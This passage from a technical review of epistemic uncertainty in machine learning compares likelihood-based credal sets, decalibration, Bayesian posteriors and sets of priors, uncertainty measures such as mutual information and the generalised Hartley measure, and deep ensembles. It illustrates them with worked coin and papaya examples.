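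The accuracies also raise a doubt about what the levels mean. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so under the definition, a level of 0.2 allows an average log loss only log(5)/50,000, or about 0.00003, above the best. A network stopped early enough to be 49% accurate is very unlikely to meet that limit. Its accuracy is easier to explain if the levels applied to the average likelihood per image. A level of 0.2 would then allow an excess log loss of log(5) ≈ 1.61 per image, which is large given that guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.30. On that reading, the experiment used a fixed tolerance that does not tighten with more data, so the link to confidence regions is lost.

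### Shifting the scores of one network

Training 20 networks is expensive, and for very large models it is often impossible. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, use a single trained network instead. A classifier computes a score z_k(x) for each class k and turns the scores into probabilities. Their method, decalibration, adds a constant c_k to the score of each class, the same for every input:

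p_k(x; c) = e^(z_k(x) + c_k) / [e^(z₁(x) + c₁) + … + e^(z_K(x) + c_K)]

Each choice of constants is a new hypothesis. The method allows those that keep the likelihood of the training data at α times its original value or more. In terms of the change in log-likelihood,

Δℓ(c) = Σᵢ [log p_{yᵢ}(xᵢ; c) − log p_{yᵢ}(xᵢ; 0)] ≥ log α

For the coin, adding a constant to the score for heads can give any chance of heads between 0 and 1, so the method reproduces the likelihood cut exactly. For a large network, it covers only a small part of the cut.

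Finding the highest probability that class k can reach at x is a convex problem, which standard software solves reliably. Δℓ is a concave function of the constants, so the allowed constants form a convex set. log p_k(x; c) is also concave, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. The lowest probability is harder to find, because minimising a concave function can produce many local minima at the edges of the set.

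Hofman and colleagues avoid the difficulty by shifting one class at a time. The allowed shifts t for class k form an interval from t⁻ to t⁺. The probability of class k rises with t, so t⁻ gives its lowest value and t⁺ its highest. With ten classes, the method solves 20 one-dimensional problems once and reuses the answers for every new input.

Decalibration needs only one trained network, which took about 36 minutes to train on CIFAR-10. The 2025 method took 3.5 hours with ten networks, and an ordinary ensemble of ten took 5.9 hours. If a trained network already exists, decalibration requires no further training. In tests of coverage against width on CIFAR-10, it did better than the 2025 method where coverage was high and about equally well where coverage was moderate.

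It was worse at detecting house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.894 at level 1.0, 0.744 at 0.8 and 0.303 at 0.4. A value below 0.5 means that familiar images usually received the higher uncertainty. Δℓ has a single peak along each shift, so if the trained network were exactly at that peak, no other shift would pass at level 1.0 and the spread would be zero. The nonzero intervals at that level must come from imperfect training or the software's numerical tolerance.

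The main weakness follows from the formula for a single shift. If the network originally gives class k the probability p, a shift of t changes it to

p eᵗ / (1 − p + p eᵗ)

This expression depends on the input x only through p. Two images with the same original probability for a class therefore get the same interval, even if one resembles thousands of training images and the other resembles none. If the allowed shifts run from −1 to 1, a probability of 0.5 becomes the interval from 0.27 to 0.73, while 0.99 becomes 0.973 to 0.996. If a network assigns a probability near 1 to the wrong class for an unfamiliar image, the intervals will therefore still be narrow.

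A constant shift also changes every prediction, including those on the training data. It therefore cannot produce two hypotheses that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere, even though out-of-distribution uncertainty comes from such pairs.

Narrow intervals can accompany a wrong prediction, as one of Hofman and colleagues' own examples shows. They applied decalibration to BiomedCLIP, a model trained on images and captions from medical articles. It misclassified a picture of a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with high confidence and narrow intervals. CLIP, a general-purpose model of the same type, is less accurate on such images overall, but it classified this one correctly, with wider intervals.

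CLIP's original training data are not available, so when they tested it on CIFAR-10, they computed the likelihood on the CIFAR-10 training images instead. The consistent set therefore contains the shifts that fit those images, whether or not they fit the data CLIP was trained on.

Löhr and colleagues' 2026 method makes the cut depend on the input directly. It still uses one trained network, but it compares the network's internal representation of x with those of the training images. Each training image counts as a fraction of an example, close to 1 if it is very similar to x and close to 0 if it is not. Let e(x) be the sum of these fractions and p̂ the mix of labels among the similar images. The credal set is based on all distributions p for which

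KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ log(1/α) / e(x)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra average log loss from predicting p when the labels follow p̂. The right-hand side is the tolerance of an ordinary likelihood cut, but it uses the effective number of training examples near x instead of the total number. If the training data contain nothing similar to x, e(x) is close to 0 and the set contains almost every distribution.

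In their comparison at level 0.95, the AUROC for house numbers was 0.980 for the new method, 0.969 for the 2025 method and 0.911 for decalibration. The 2025 paper reported 0.917 for its own method at the same level, so gaps of a few hundredths may reflect details of the set-up. The gap was larger when they trained a network on images of blood cells and tested it on images of retinas. The new method scored 0.995, while the 2025 method scored 0.105 and decalibration 0.258, both far worse than chance. But the advantage depends on how the network represents images internally. If it represents an unfamiliar image much like a familiar one, e(x) will be high and the credal set too narrow.

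## Posterior probability as a degree of consistency

A likelihood cut records only whether a hypothesis reaches the chosen level. At a level of 0.15, a hypothesis with a relative likelihood of 0.16 counts as much as the best one, while a hypothesis with 0.14 doesn't count at all. Bayes' rule keeps every hypothesis and gives each one a weight. The learner starts with a prior, p(h), which is the probability of each hypothesis before the data arrive. The posterior is

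p(h | D) = p(h) p(D | h) / Σ p(h′) p(D | h′)

where the sum runs over all h′ in H. The numerator is prior times likelihood, and dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1. This is the rating by degree that de Mathelin and colleagues list beside the pass-or-fail tests.

When labels contain no noise, every likelihood is 1 or 0, so Bayes' rule gives hypotheses outside the version space zero probability and multiplies the priors of the rest by a common factor. With equal priors and data set A, thresholds 4 to 7 each have a posterior of 1/4. The probability of "tasty" at softness 7 is then 3/4, which is the share of the remaining hypotheses that predict "tasty". Mitchell suggested using this share as a probability.

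### Data set B with one wrong verdict in ten

Suppose again that 10% of the newcomer's verdicts are wrong, and that all eleven thresholds have the same prior. Each extra error then divides a threshold's likelihood by nine.

| Thresholds | Errors in five | Weight relative to the best | Posterior of each | Posterior of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.183 | 0.914 |
| 2, 3, 8, 10 | 2 | 1/9 | 0.020 | 0.081 |
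| 0, 1 | 3 | 1/81 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The relative weights add up to 5 + 4/9 + 2/81 ≈ 5.47. At softness 6, thresholds 0 to 5 predict "tasty", and their share of the total weight is (2 + 2/9 + 2/81) / 5.47 ≈ 0.41. At softness 3, only thresholds 0 to 2 do, and their share is (1/9 + 2/81) / 5.47 ≈ 0.025.

The likelihood cut at 0.15 settles softness 3 but not softness 6. The looser cut at 0.1 leaves both open, although the evidence against "tasty" is far stronger at softness 3. The posterior shows this difference without needing a cutoff. But it never rules "tasty" out, so a newcomer who wants a definite answer still has to decide whether a probability of 0.025 is small enough to ignore.

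Posterior weights add up across hypotheses, unlike relative likelihoods. *Learning Probabilities* (2019), which ranks probability distributions by plausibility, describes this as a fundamental difference between the two approaches. Suppose one hypothesis has a relative likelihood of 1 and predicts "tasty", while a hundred others have 0.05 each and predict "not tasty". A cut at 0.15 keeps only the first hypothesis. With equal priors, however, the hundred others together hold 5/6 of the posterior. If they are minor variants of one rule, it may be more sensible to split a single hypothesis's prior among them, which reduces their combined share to less than 5%. The data are the same in both cases, so the answer depends on how the learner sets the prior.

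### What averaging removes

To predict a single outcome, a Bayesian learner averages the hypotheses' predictions, using the posterior as weights:

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, h) p(h | D)

At softness 6, thresholds with a total weight of 0.41 give a recorded verdict of "tasty" a probability of 0.9, and thresholds with the other 0.59 give it a probability of 0.1. The weighted average is about 0.43. The predicted probability would be the same for a fruit whose taste was known to be random, with a 43% chance of a "tasty" verdict. More examples could move the first prediction close to 0.9 or 0.1, but they would not change the second.

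The fair coin and the untested coin, which both average to one half, are the extreme case. The difference between them reappears in predictions about two tosses together. Two heads in a row have a probability of 1/4 for the fair coin. For the unknown coin, with every bias equally likely at first, the probability is

∫₀¹ a² da = 1/3

because a coin that lands heads once is more likely to favour heads. Bayes' rule therefore does not lose the distinction. The learner loses it by keeping only the average for the next toss.

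The remedy is to keep the whole distribution of predictions, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman call a second-order probability. For the coin, its standard deviation is one simple measure of epistemic uncertainty:

| What the gambler knows | Average chance of heads | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 0.500 | 0 |
| Nothing, with an even prior | 0.500 | 0.289 |
| 6 heads in 10 tosses, with an even prior | 0.583 | 0.137 |
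| 60 heads in 100 tosses, with an even prior | 0.598 | 0.048 |

The average hardly changes between the last two rows, while the standard deviation falls by almost two thirds. Another common measure is mutual information, the amount of information the next outcome is expected to give about the hypothesis.

Some learners save computation by keeping only the hypothesis with the highest posterior, which hides epistemic uncertainty too. In data set B, five thresholds tie for the highest posterior.

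### The dispute over even priors

Hüllermeier and Waegeman doubt that any single probability distribution can represent ignorance, even the uniform prior that seems the natural choice, because the total weight is fixed at 1. Giving more probability to one hypothesis means taking it from others, whereas adding a hypothesis to a set leaves the others as possible as before.

An even prior also depends on how the learner describes the problem. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) uses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's puzzle about a factory that makes cubic boxes with sides of up to 2 metres. If all side lengths are equally likely, the next box has a side of at most 1 metre with probability 1/2. If all face areas up to the maximum of 4 square metres are equally likely, the next box has a face of at most 1 square metre with probability 1/4. The two even priors contradict each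 other because a box with a side of at most 1 metre is the same as a box with a face of at most 1 square metre.

The unknown coin has the same problem. A gambler who knows nothing about the chance of heads, a, also knows nothing about a², the chance of two heads in a row. But an even prior over a² makes the average chance of heads 2/3, while an even prior over a makes it 1/2. The papaya thresholds are also affected. If the newcomer adds the half grades 6.5 and 7.5 to the softness scale, six thresholds fit data set A instead of four. With equal priors, the weight on "tasty" at softness 6 then drops from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the newcomer has tasted no more papayas. The prediction set at softness 6 contains both labels on either scale.

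In neural networks, the prior usually applies to the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The standard prior is a bell curve centred on zero for each weight. De Mathelin and colleagues cite earlier work that found this prior "unintentionally informative". They argue that it puts most of its probability on networks with small weights, although networks with large weights can explain the data equally well and may predict differently elsewhere. A user who chooses this prior for convenience may therefore be making a strong assumption about predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

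Löhr and colleagues conclude that using a distribution over hypotheses always requires assuming more than dividing them into plausible and implausible ones. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) repeats this argument for credal sets.

One Bayesian reply is to choose the prior by a rule that does not depend on the description. Harold Jeffreys proposed such a rule in 1946. It derives the prior from the likelihood and gives equivalent answers for a and a², but the prior then depends on the planned experiment. Another reply, which Bradley attributes to Jon Williamson, is that the evidence indicates which quantity is basic. If the factory describes its boxes by side length, the even prior belongs on side length.

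A further reply is that sets are arbitrary too, because a sharp cut needs a level. Nothing in data set B favours 0.15 over 0.1, yet the choice decides whether softness 3 counts as settled. The learner also discards evidence that distinguishes the hypotheses inside the cut. At a level of 0.1, thresholds 2 and 5 are both simply "possible", even though the data are nine times as probable under threshold 5. *Representing credal imprecision* (Lassiter, 2020) instead defends hierarchical models, which represent imprecision by degrees by putting a distribution over distributions.

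Bayesians also point out that evidence tends to overwhelm the prior. After 6 heads in 10 tosses, the average chance of heads is 0.583 with an even prior over a and 0.615 with an even prior over a². After 60 heads in 100, it is 0.598 and 0.602. But evidence cannot overwhelm the prior between two hypotheses that make the same predictions for every training input. They have the same likelihood, so the ratio of their posteriors always equals the ratio of their priors. The posterior is therefore the better guide where data are plentiful, because it uses evidence that a cut discards. Far from the data, its weights may only repeat the prior, and a set then describes the uncertainty more faithfully.

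### Sets of priors

A middle position keeps Bayes' rule but drops the requirement to choose one prior. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification*, call such a learner a Levi agent, after the philosopher Isaac Levi. The agent starts with a set of priors, updates each one by Bayes' rule, and averages the hypotheses' predictions under each posterior. The result is a credal set with one averaged prediction per prior. Statisticians call this approach robust Bayesian inference. The survey *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) describes how to report the lowest and highest posterior probability of a claim.

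Lecture slides from NC State (2022) give formulas for a simple case, in which the learner trusts a base prior but leaves a fraction ε of the weight free to go anywhere. For the claim that a papaya is tasty, let m be the average likelihood of all thresholds under the base prior, and m₁ the part of that average contributed by thresholds that predict "tasty". Let s₁ be the highest likelihood among those thresholds and s₀ the highest among the rest. Then

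lowest = (1 − ε)m₁ / [(1 − ε)m + εs₀]

highest = [(1 − ε)m₁ + εs₁] / [(1 − ε)m + εs₁]

The weight on "tasty" is lowest when all the free weight goes to the best-fitting threshold that predicts "not tasty", and highest when it all goes to the best-fitting one that predicts "tasty". For data set B with equal base priors and ε = 0.1, it ranges from 0.34 to 0.52 at softness 6, and from 0.02 to 0.05 at softness 3. The newcomer can therefore be fairly sure about softness 3 without defending an exact prior. If ε is 1, every prior is allowed, and both intervals run from 0 to 1 whatever the data.

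Philosophers call this failure to learn belief inertia. Bradley shows that it can occur even if every prior in the set learns. He considers priors for a coin with two parameters: γ, the initial probability of heads, and λ, which measures how stubborn the prior is. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

(γλ + h) / (λ + n)

The even prior has γ = 1/2 and λ = 2. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, a prior with γ = 0.01 and λ = 1,000 gives a probability of only 0.06 for heads on the next toss. The estimate from each prior eventually approaches the true chance, but if λ has no upper limit, the set always contains priors whose estimates have barely changed. Excluding extreme values of γ doesn't help, because large values of λ cause the slow updating.

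Bradley's solution, which goes back to the statistician Peter Walley, is to put a maximum on λ and leave γ free. The probability of heads then lies between

h / (n + λ) and (h + λ) / (n + λ)

where λ is now the maximum. With a maximum of 2, the interval is 0 to 1 before the first toss, 0.50 to 0.67 after 6 heads in 10, and 0.588 to 0.608 after 60 in 100. The same formula resolves the box puzzle. It uses only the number of boxes and how many were small, so it makes no difference whether the learner sorts them by side or by face.

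The maximum is still a choice. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report Lassiter's objection that learning is impossible with the set of all priors and that any smaller set looks arbitrary. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) answers that it makes more sense to use sets that come close to ignorance than to insist on all priors. Bradley accepts that logic does not fix λ and treats it as a measure of how cautiously a person wants to learn. One could also grade the priors by reliability, as Gärdenfors and Sahlin proposed in 1982. Cattaneo writes in *Unreliable Probabilities and Statistical Learning* that an ungraded set is the special case in which all priors are equally reliable, but that the meaning of the grades is unclear.

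Learning is easier to guarantee when the set of priors is more restricted. DeRoberts and Hartigan place the prior between a lower and an upper measure and prove that, under weak conditions, the resulting bounds converge to the truth as data accumulate.

New information can also make a set wider, which is called dilation. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) illustrates it with a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias. Before either toss, the probability that they match is 1/2, whatever the second coin's bias. If the fair coin lands heads, a match requires heads from the second coin, and the probability becomes the whole interval from 0 to 1. Tails gives the same interval. Critics find it odd that a gambler should become less certain whichever way the fair coin lands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the defence that each prior in the set responds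 sensibly. A prior that favours heads on the second coin makes a match more likely after heads and less likely after tails. The gambler was ignorant of the second coin's bias all along, but that ignorance affects the probability of a match only once the fair coin's result is known.

The width of the set has a more serious drawback as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, because it reflects disagreement among priors after each has already averaged over the hypotheses. With a single prior the width is zero, however much the hypotheses disagree. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, Bradley's interval is only 0.02 wide, while the interval from the likelihood cut at 0.147 runs from 0.502 to 0.693. Bradley's interval is narrow because the choice of prior hardly matters any more, but the chance of heads is still uncertain by several percentage points. A Levi agent should therefore keep the spread within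 each posterior as well as the averages.

*CREDO* (2026), a method for predicting numbers, turns a single posterior back into a set without averaging first. Each hypothesis gives a range for the outcome at x. The method discards the hypotheses with the lowest lower ends, up to a posterior weight of γ/2, and those with the highest upper ends, up to the same weight. (This γ is a trimming level, unrelated to Bradley's.) The remaining hypotheses hold at least 1 − γ of the posterior, and the spread of their ranges represents the epistemic uncertainty. In data set B, trimming 5% from each end would remove the newcomer's thresholds that predict "tasty" at softness 3, since they hold only 2.5% of the posterior, but both answers would remain at softness 6. A cautious learner can bound the risk of an action by the worst prediction of any hypothesis left in such a set.

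## Measuring the spread of predictions

The last step of the definition turns the predictions of the consistent hypotheses into one number. The set of hypotheses alone determines the range of the predictions, but their average and variance also depend on the weight given to each hypothesis.

The result of equal weighting depends on what is weighted equally, so the choice is less neutral than it looks. Suppose a model has two switches. If both are on, it gives a certain papaya a 0.9 chance of being tasty. The other three settings all give 0.1, and they agree about every other papaya too. The four settings therefore describe only two hypotheses. If the data allow all four, weighting the settings equally gives the second hypothesis three times the weight of the first.

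| Equal weight on | Range | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two hypotheses | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| The four settings | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.12 |

Neural networks are like this model on a huge scale, since many combinations of weights compute the same function. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) cites work by Rügamer in which the parameters stay uncertain even after the data have identified the function. This uncertainty does not affect any prediction.

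Researchers usually train or sample a handful of networks and weight their predictions equally. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that this puts a uniform distribution on the sampled predictions, not on the networks that could have produced them. The same predictions can also be treated as a credal set.

### Two papayas and six measures

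Suppose four equally weighted hypotheses survive, and they give two papayas these chances of being tasty:

- green papaya: 0.05, 0.05, 0.35, 0.35
- yellow papaya: 0.30, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70

Let a be the lowest chance, b the highest and p̄ the average. Two of the measures below use Shannon entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin.

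| Measure | Definition | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible labels | Labels that at least one hypothesis considers the more likely | 1 | 2 |
| Interval width | b − a | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Generalised Hartley measure | Explained below | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Entropy difference | Highest minus lowest H(p) for p between a and b | 0.648 | 0.119 |
| Variance | Average of (p − p̄)² | 0.0225 | 0.0213 |
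| Mutual information | H(p̄) minus the average of H(p) | 0.112 | 0.063 |

The first three measures rate the yellow papaya as more uncertain, and the last three rate the green one as more uncertain.

Counting labels suits a version space, whose members name a label outright. Ralph Hartley proposed the logarithm of such a count in 1928, so one possible label gives 0 bits and two give 1 bit. The generalised Hartley measure extends this to credal sets by dividing a total of 1 among groups of labels. For the yellow papaya, every hypothesis gives "tasty" at least 0.3 and "not tasty" at least 0.3, so each label receives a share of 0.3. The remaining 0.4 could go to either label, so it belongs to the pair. The measure multiplies each group's share m(A) by the logarithm of the group's size:

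GH = Σ m(A) log₂ |A|

Single labels contribute nothing, because log₂ 1 = 0. With two labels, the result is always the interval width.

### Why the rankings differ

Variance depends on where the weight lies within the interval. The four predictions for the green papaya all lie at the ends, while two of those for the yellow papaya lie near the middle. The effect is much larger if 99 hypotheses predict 0.1 and one predicts 0.9. The width is then 0.8, the same as for an even split between the two predictions, but the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.006. Ignoring the outlying prediction is sensible if the weights reflect evidence, but harder to justify if they reflect only how often a training procedure happened to produce each kind of network.

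The two entropy measures depend on location as well. Entropy rises steeply near 0 and is almost flat near 1/2. Between 0.05 and 0.35 it rises by 0.65 bits, and between 0.35 and 0.5 by only 0.07. For small spreads, mutual information is roughly

variance / [2 ln 2 × p̄(1 − p̄)]

which is the two-label case of an approximation in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026). The denominator is 0.22 for the green papaya and 0.35 for the yellow one, so an equal variance counts for more near the boundary.

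The right ranking depends on the purpose. A shopper who only has to decide whether to buy can easily reject the green papaya, because it isn't worth buying under any of the four hypotheses. An insurer who pays out whenever a papaya turns out tasty has more trouble with the green one, because the expected payout could differ by a factor of seven depending on which hypothesis is right, compared with a factor of 2.3 for the yellow one.

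### Plausibility against firmness of support

Senge and colleagues proposed a measure in 2014 that needs neither weights nor a cut-off for the consistent set. Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, later used it to choose which examples to label. It compares how plausible each hypothesis is with how firmly it favours a label. Let γ(h) be the relative likelihood of h, and p_h the chance of "tasty" that h predicts. The support for each label is

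support(tasty) = max over h of min[γ(h), 2p_h − 1]

support(not tasty) = max over h of min[γ(h), 1 − 2p_h]

The minimum means that a hypothesis can't support a label more strongly than its own plausibility allows. Epistemic uncertainty is the smaller of the two supports, so it is high only if plausible hypotheses firmly favour opposite labels. Aleatoric uncertainty is 1 minus the larger support, so it is high if no plausible hypothesis firmly favours either label. For the coins of earlier sections, the values are:

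| Evidence | Support for heads | Support for tails | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 heads in 10 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 60 heads in 100 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Coin known to be fair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After ten tosses, the support for tails comes from the hypothesis that heads has a chance of 0.355. This hypothesis has a relative likelihood of 0.29 and makes tails more probable than heads by 0.29. Raising the chance of heads towards 0.5 makes the hypothesis more plausible but reduces the margin for tails, and lowering it does the opposite. Nguyen and colleagues apply the same calculation to the training examples near a query, so six tasty and four untasty papayas nearby give the values in the second row.

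If the four hypotheses about the two papayas are fully plausible and no others are, the yellow papaya has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.4. The green one has none if we count negative support as zero. The measure ignores disagreement that doesn't change the preferred label, so it suits the shopper but not the insurer.

### Objections to the measures for credal sets

A common approach to credal sets divides total uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. Total uncertainty is usually measured by the upper entropy, the highest entropy of any distribution in the set. One option is to use the lower entropy, the lowest in the set, as the aleatoric part and subtract it from the total to get the epistemic part. Another is to measure the epistemic part with the generalised Hartley measure and treat the remainder as aleatoric.

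Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker (2022), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object that the total stops changing once the set contains the even distribution. It is 1 bit both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin nobody has tossed. They also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to the total. A completely ignorant learner should have the highest total and the highest epistemic uncertainty. If both scales have the same maximum, subtracting epistemic uncertainty from the total leaves an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, which makes sense only as a lower bound because the learner doesn't know how random the outcome is.

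They object that the entropy difference changes in the wrong direction when an interval moves. If the chances of "tasty" run from 0.3 to 0.7, the difference is 0.119. If the interval moves down to 0–0.4, the difference rises to 0.971, although every hypothesis now favours the same label. They explain that the entropy difference describes uncertainty about how random the outcome is, whereas the Hartley measure describes uncertainty about the probability itself.

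For two labels, they propose a different total and split it as follows:

min(1 − a, b) = min(a, 1 − b) + (b − a)

The first term on the right is the smallest error rate that the best guess could have under any distribution in the interval, so it is a lower bound on the aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the interval width. For the yellow papaya the equation is 0.7 = 0.3 + 0.4, and for the green one it is 0.35 = 0.05 + 0.30. Hüllermeier and colleagues prove that this is the only total that meets six conditions, including that widening an interval has the same effect wherever it lies. They admit that the scales are peculiar, because the epistemic part can reach 1 and the aleatoric part only 1/2. A fair coin therefore has half the total uncertainty of an untested one. This difference reflects what the gambler knows about the coins, but the fair coin is no better for betting on the next toss.

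The measures were tested on nine data sets with two classes each, using random forests, which are collections of decision trees. The forest could decline to answer the cases with the highest measured uncertainty. If a measure is useful, the forest should then be more accurate on the remaining cases. The two measures computed as differences, the entropy difference and the upper entropy minus the Hartley measure, did clearly worse than the others.

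### Mutual information and its critics

Hofman and colleagues still describe the split into average entropy and mutual information as standard practice, especially in deep learning. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, tested this split against properties they expect of any good measure. They argue that epistemic uncertainty should be highest when every probability is equally likely, should not fall when the predictions spread out around the same average, and should stay the same when the whole distribution of predictions merely shifts.

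Mutual information lacks the first property. For an untested coin with a uniform prior over its bias, mutual information is 0.28 bits and the average entropy is 0.72 bits. For a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit. Wimmer and colleagues consider this backwards, because the gambler knows more about the second coin. They conclude that mutual information measures divergence or conflict more than ignorance.

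This objection is weak under the definition used here, because epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement among the surviving hypotheses, not their number. The objection also applies to variance, which is 1/4 for the coin with identical sides and 1/12 for the untested coin. Interval width is 1 for both.

Wimmer and colleagues also report that mutual information lacks the second property, but their example does not show this. It compares an even split between 0.45 and 0.95, which averages 0.7, with a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, which averages 0.5. When predictions spread out around the same average, the first term, H(p̄), stays the same, and the average entropy cannot rise because entropy is concave. Mutual information therefore cannot fall. *Not Just How Much, But Where* reaches the same conclusion for its own approximation.

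The third property fails, though by less than the 2022 paper suggests. Predictions spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 have a mutual information of 0.039 bits. Shifting them to between 0.45 and 0.85 raises it to 0.043 bits, or by about 11%. The paper gives these values as 0.04 and 0.08, so the shift appears to double the uncertainty. The effect is stronger closer to 0 or 1, as the green papaya example shows. *Not Just How Much, But Where* treats this sensitivity as a correction for predictions near the boundary.

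One alternative is variance, which does not change when all the predictions shift by the same amount. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) computes the variance for each label and adds the results. With two labels, the sum is twice the variance in the table.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reply that such properties should not be the starting point. They derive the measure from the loss function instead. The loss must be strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster minimises the expected loss only by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Each such loss has its own entropy and its own divergence D, a measure of how far apart two predictions are. The entropy of the average prediction then splits into

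average entropy of the hypotheses + average of D(p_h, p̄)

The second term is mutual information under log loss and the variance summed over the labels under squared loss, so choosing between the two measures means choosing a loss. Under log loss, predicting 0.01 when the true probability is 0.1 adds about 0.21 bits to the expected loss, while predicting 0.41 when it is 0.5 adds only about 0.02. Mutual information is therefore meant to depend on where the predictions lie between 0 and 1, as well as on how far apart they are. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) likewise adjusts the measure to the prediction task.

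This explains why the measures disagree, but it does not help a user who has no particular loss in mind choose among them. Alamri and colleagues identify a third quantity, the divergence between the average prediction and the truth, which they call grounding. Nobody can compute it from the predictions alone, so no measure of spread reveals a mistake that all the hypotheses share.

*On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) defends this separation. Its measures are based on the smallest regions that contain a given share of the learner's probability. These measures assign low epistemic uncertainty to a confident learner even if its predictions are badly wrong. The paper considers this correct, because otherwise nobody could describe two learners as equally sure of their models when one predicts far better.

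Wimmer and colleagues also found problems with these measures in experiments. They trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available data and expected the aleatoric estimate to rise towards its true value as the training set grew. In three of four cases it started high and fell, so the estimates from small training sets probably included some epistemic uncertainty. When they reduced the images to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply, but mutual information stayed low in most cases.

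These results may depend on how the predictions were sampled as well as on the formula. Each estimate used only ten predictions, from either ten separately trained networks or ten random variations of one network. On pictures of shapes that belonged to no training class, almost only the epistemic estimate rose with variations of one network, while both the epistemic and aleatoric estimates rose with separate networks. If a sample misses the hypotheses that disagree, any measure of spread will be low.

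### When the size of the set misleads

With two labels, a convex credal set is an interval, and its length is also the greatest disagreement between any two members. *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure* (2023), by Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier, shows that volume is a good measure of epistemic uncertainty for two labels but not for more. In an extreme case with three labels, the set contains two predictions, each certain of a different label, and all their weighted averages. These distributions form a line segment, which has no area, so the measured uncertainty is zero even though the two predictions disagree completely.

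Average interval width shrinks as the number of labels grows, even when the hypotheses disagree completely. If two hypotheses assign probability 1 to different labels, those two labels have intervals of width 1 and all others have width 0, so the average is 0.2 with ten labels and 0.002 with a thousand. Löhr and colleagues use this average to judge how informative their credal sets are, and state that they do not use it to measure epistemic uncertainty. Their sets also widen when the user lowers the level α, although this does not increase the learner's epistemic uncertainty.

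González-García and colleagues instead measure the largest distance between any two members, in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*. For K labels, their epistemic uncertainty is

¼ × max over p, q in the set of (|p₁ − q₁| + … + |p_K − q_K|)

With two labels, the new measure is half the interval width. If two hypotheses are certain of different labels, it takes its highest possible value, 1/2, however many other labels there are. It does not change when the whole set shifts, and computing it only requires comparing the original predictions in pairs. The generalised Hartley measure needs up to 3^K steps for K labels, which is 59,049 for ten labels and about 3.5 billion for twenty. However, the new measure depends entirely on the two most distant members, so one badly trained network can determine the result.

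They compared the measures on 64 data sets, again by letting a classifier reject the most uncertain cases. The scores below are its accuracy in per cent, averaged over all rejection rates. The times are for computing each measure on a whole test set.

| Measure | Score, up to 10 labels (59 data sets) | Score, more than 10 labels (5 data sets) | Seconds, up to 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest distance | 86.8 | 89.8 | 0.004 |
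| Generalised Hartley | 87.1 | Not reported | 8.7 |
| Entropy difference | 79.5 | 84.5 | 9.3 |
| Their aleatoric measure | 89.2 | 92.9 | 0.3 |

The entropy difference does worst, as it did in the 2022 experiments. The aleatoric measure does best, which shows a limit of the test. A classifier also makes mistakes on cases that are truly random, and declining those raises its accuracy too, so any score that predicts errors does well, whether or not it reflects a lack of knowledge.

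Wang and colleagues compared sets and distributions using the same predictions for both, so that differences between networks could not affect the result. They used three measures for each representation, six kinds of predictive model and 14 benchmarks. Neither representation was better under every measure, and different measures gave substantially different results even for the same representation. If one method uses mutual information and another uses interval width, a difference in their scores may therefore come from the measure rather than the hypotheses each method found.

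## Finding consistent hypotheses in neural networks

A measure of spread reflects only the hypotheses that someone has found. A computer can check all eleven papaya thresholds, but a neural network's hypothesis space is infinite, because each of its thousands to billions of adjustable weights can take any value. The weights that fit the data also have no simple description, because the training loss is a complicated, nonlinear function of them. De Mathelin and colleagues therefore consider it generally impossible to determine the consistent set of a deep network.

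Researchers instead sample the set by retraining with a different random seed or a resampled data set, switching off random parts of a trained network, or searching directly for changes to its weights (*Allocation Multiplicity*, 2025). Apicella and colleagues call the sampled models the "empirical Rashomon set" because it contains only near-best models that the chosen procedure can reach.

### Ensembles of separately trained networks

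The most common method is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in 2017. An engineer trains several networks, often five, on the same data, each with different random initial weights and a different ordering of the examples. Their disagreement is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The usual justification, given in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), is that separately trained networks end up in different low-loss regions and so roughly resemble draws from the posterior.

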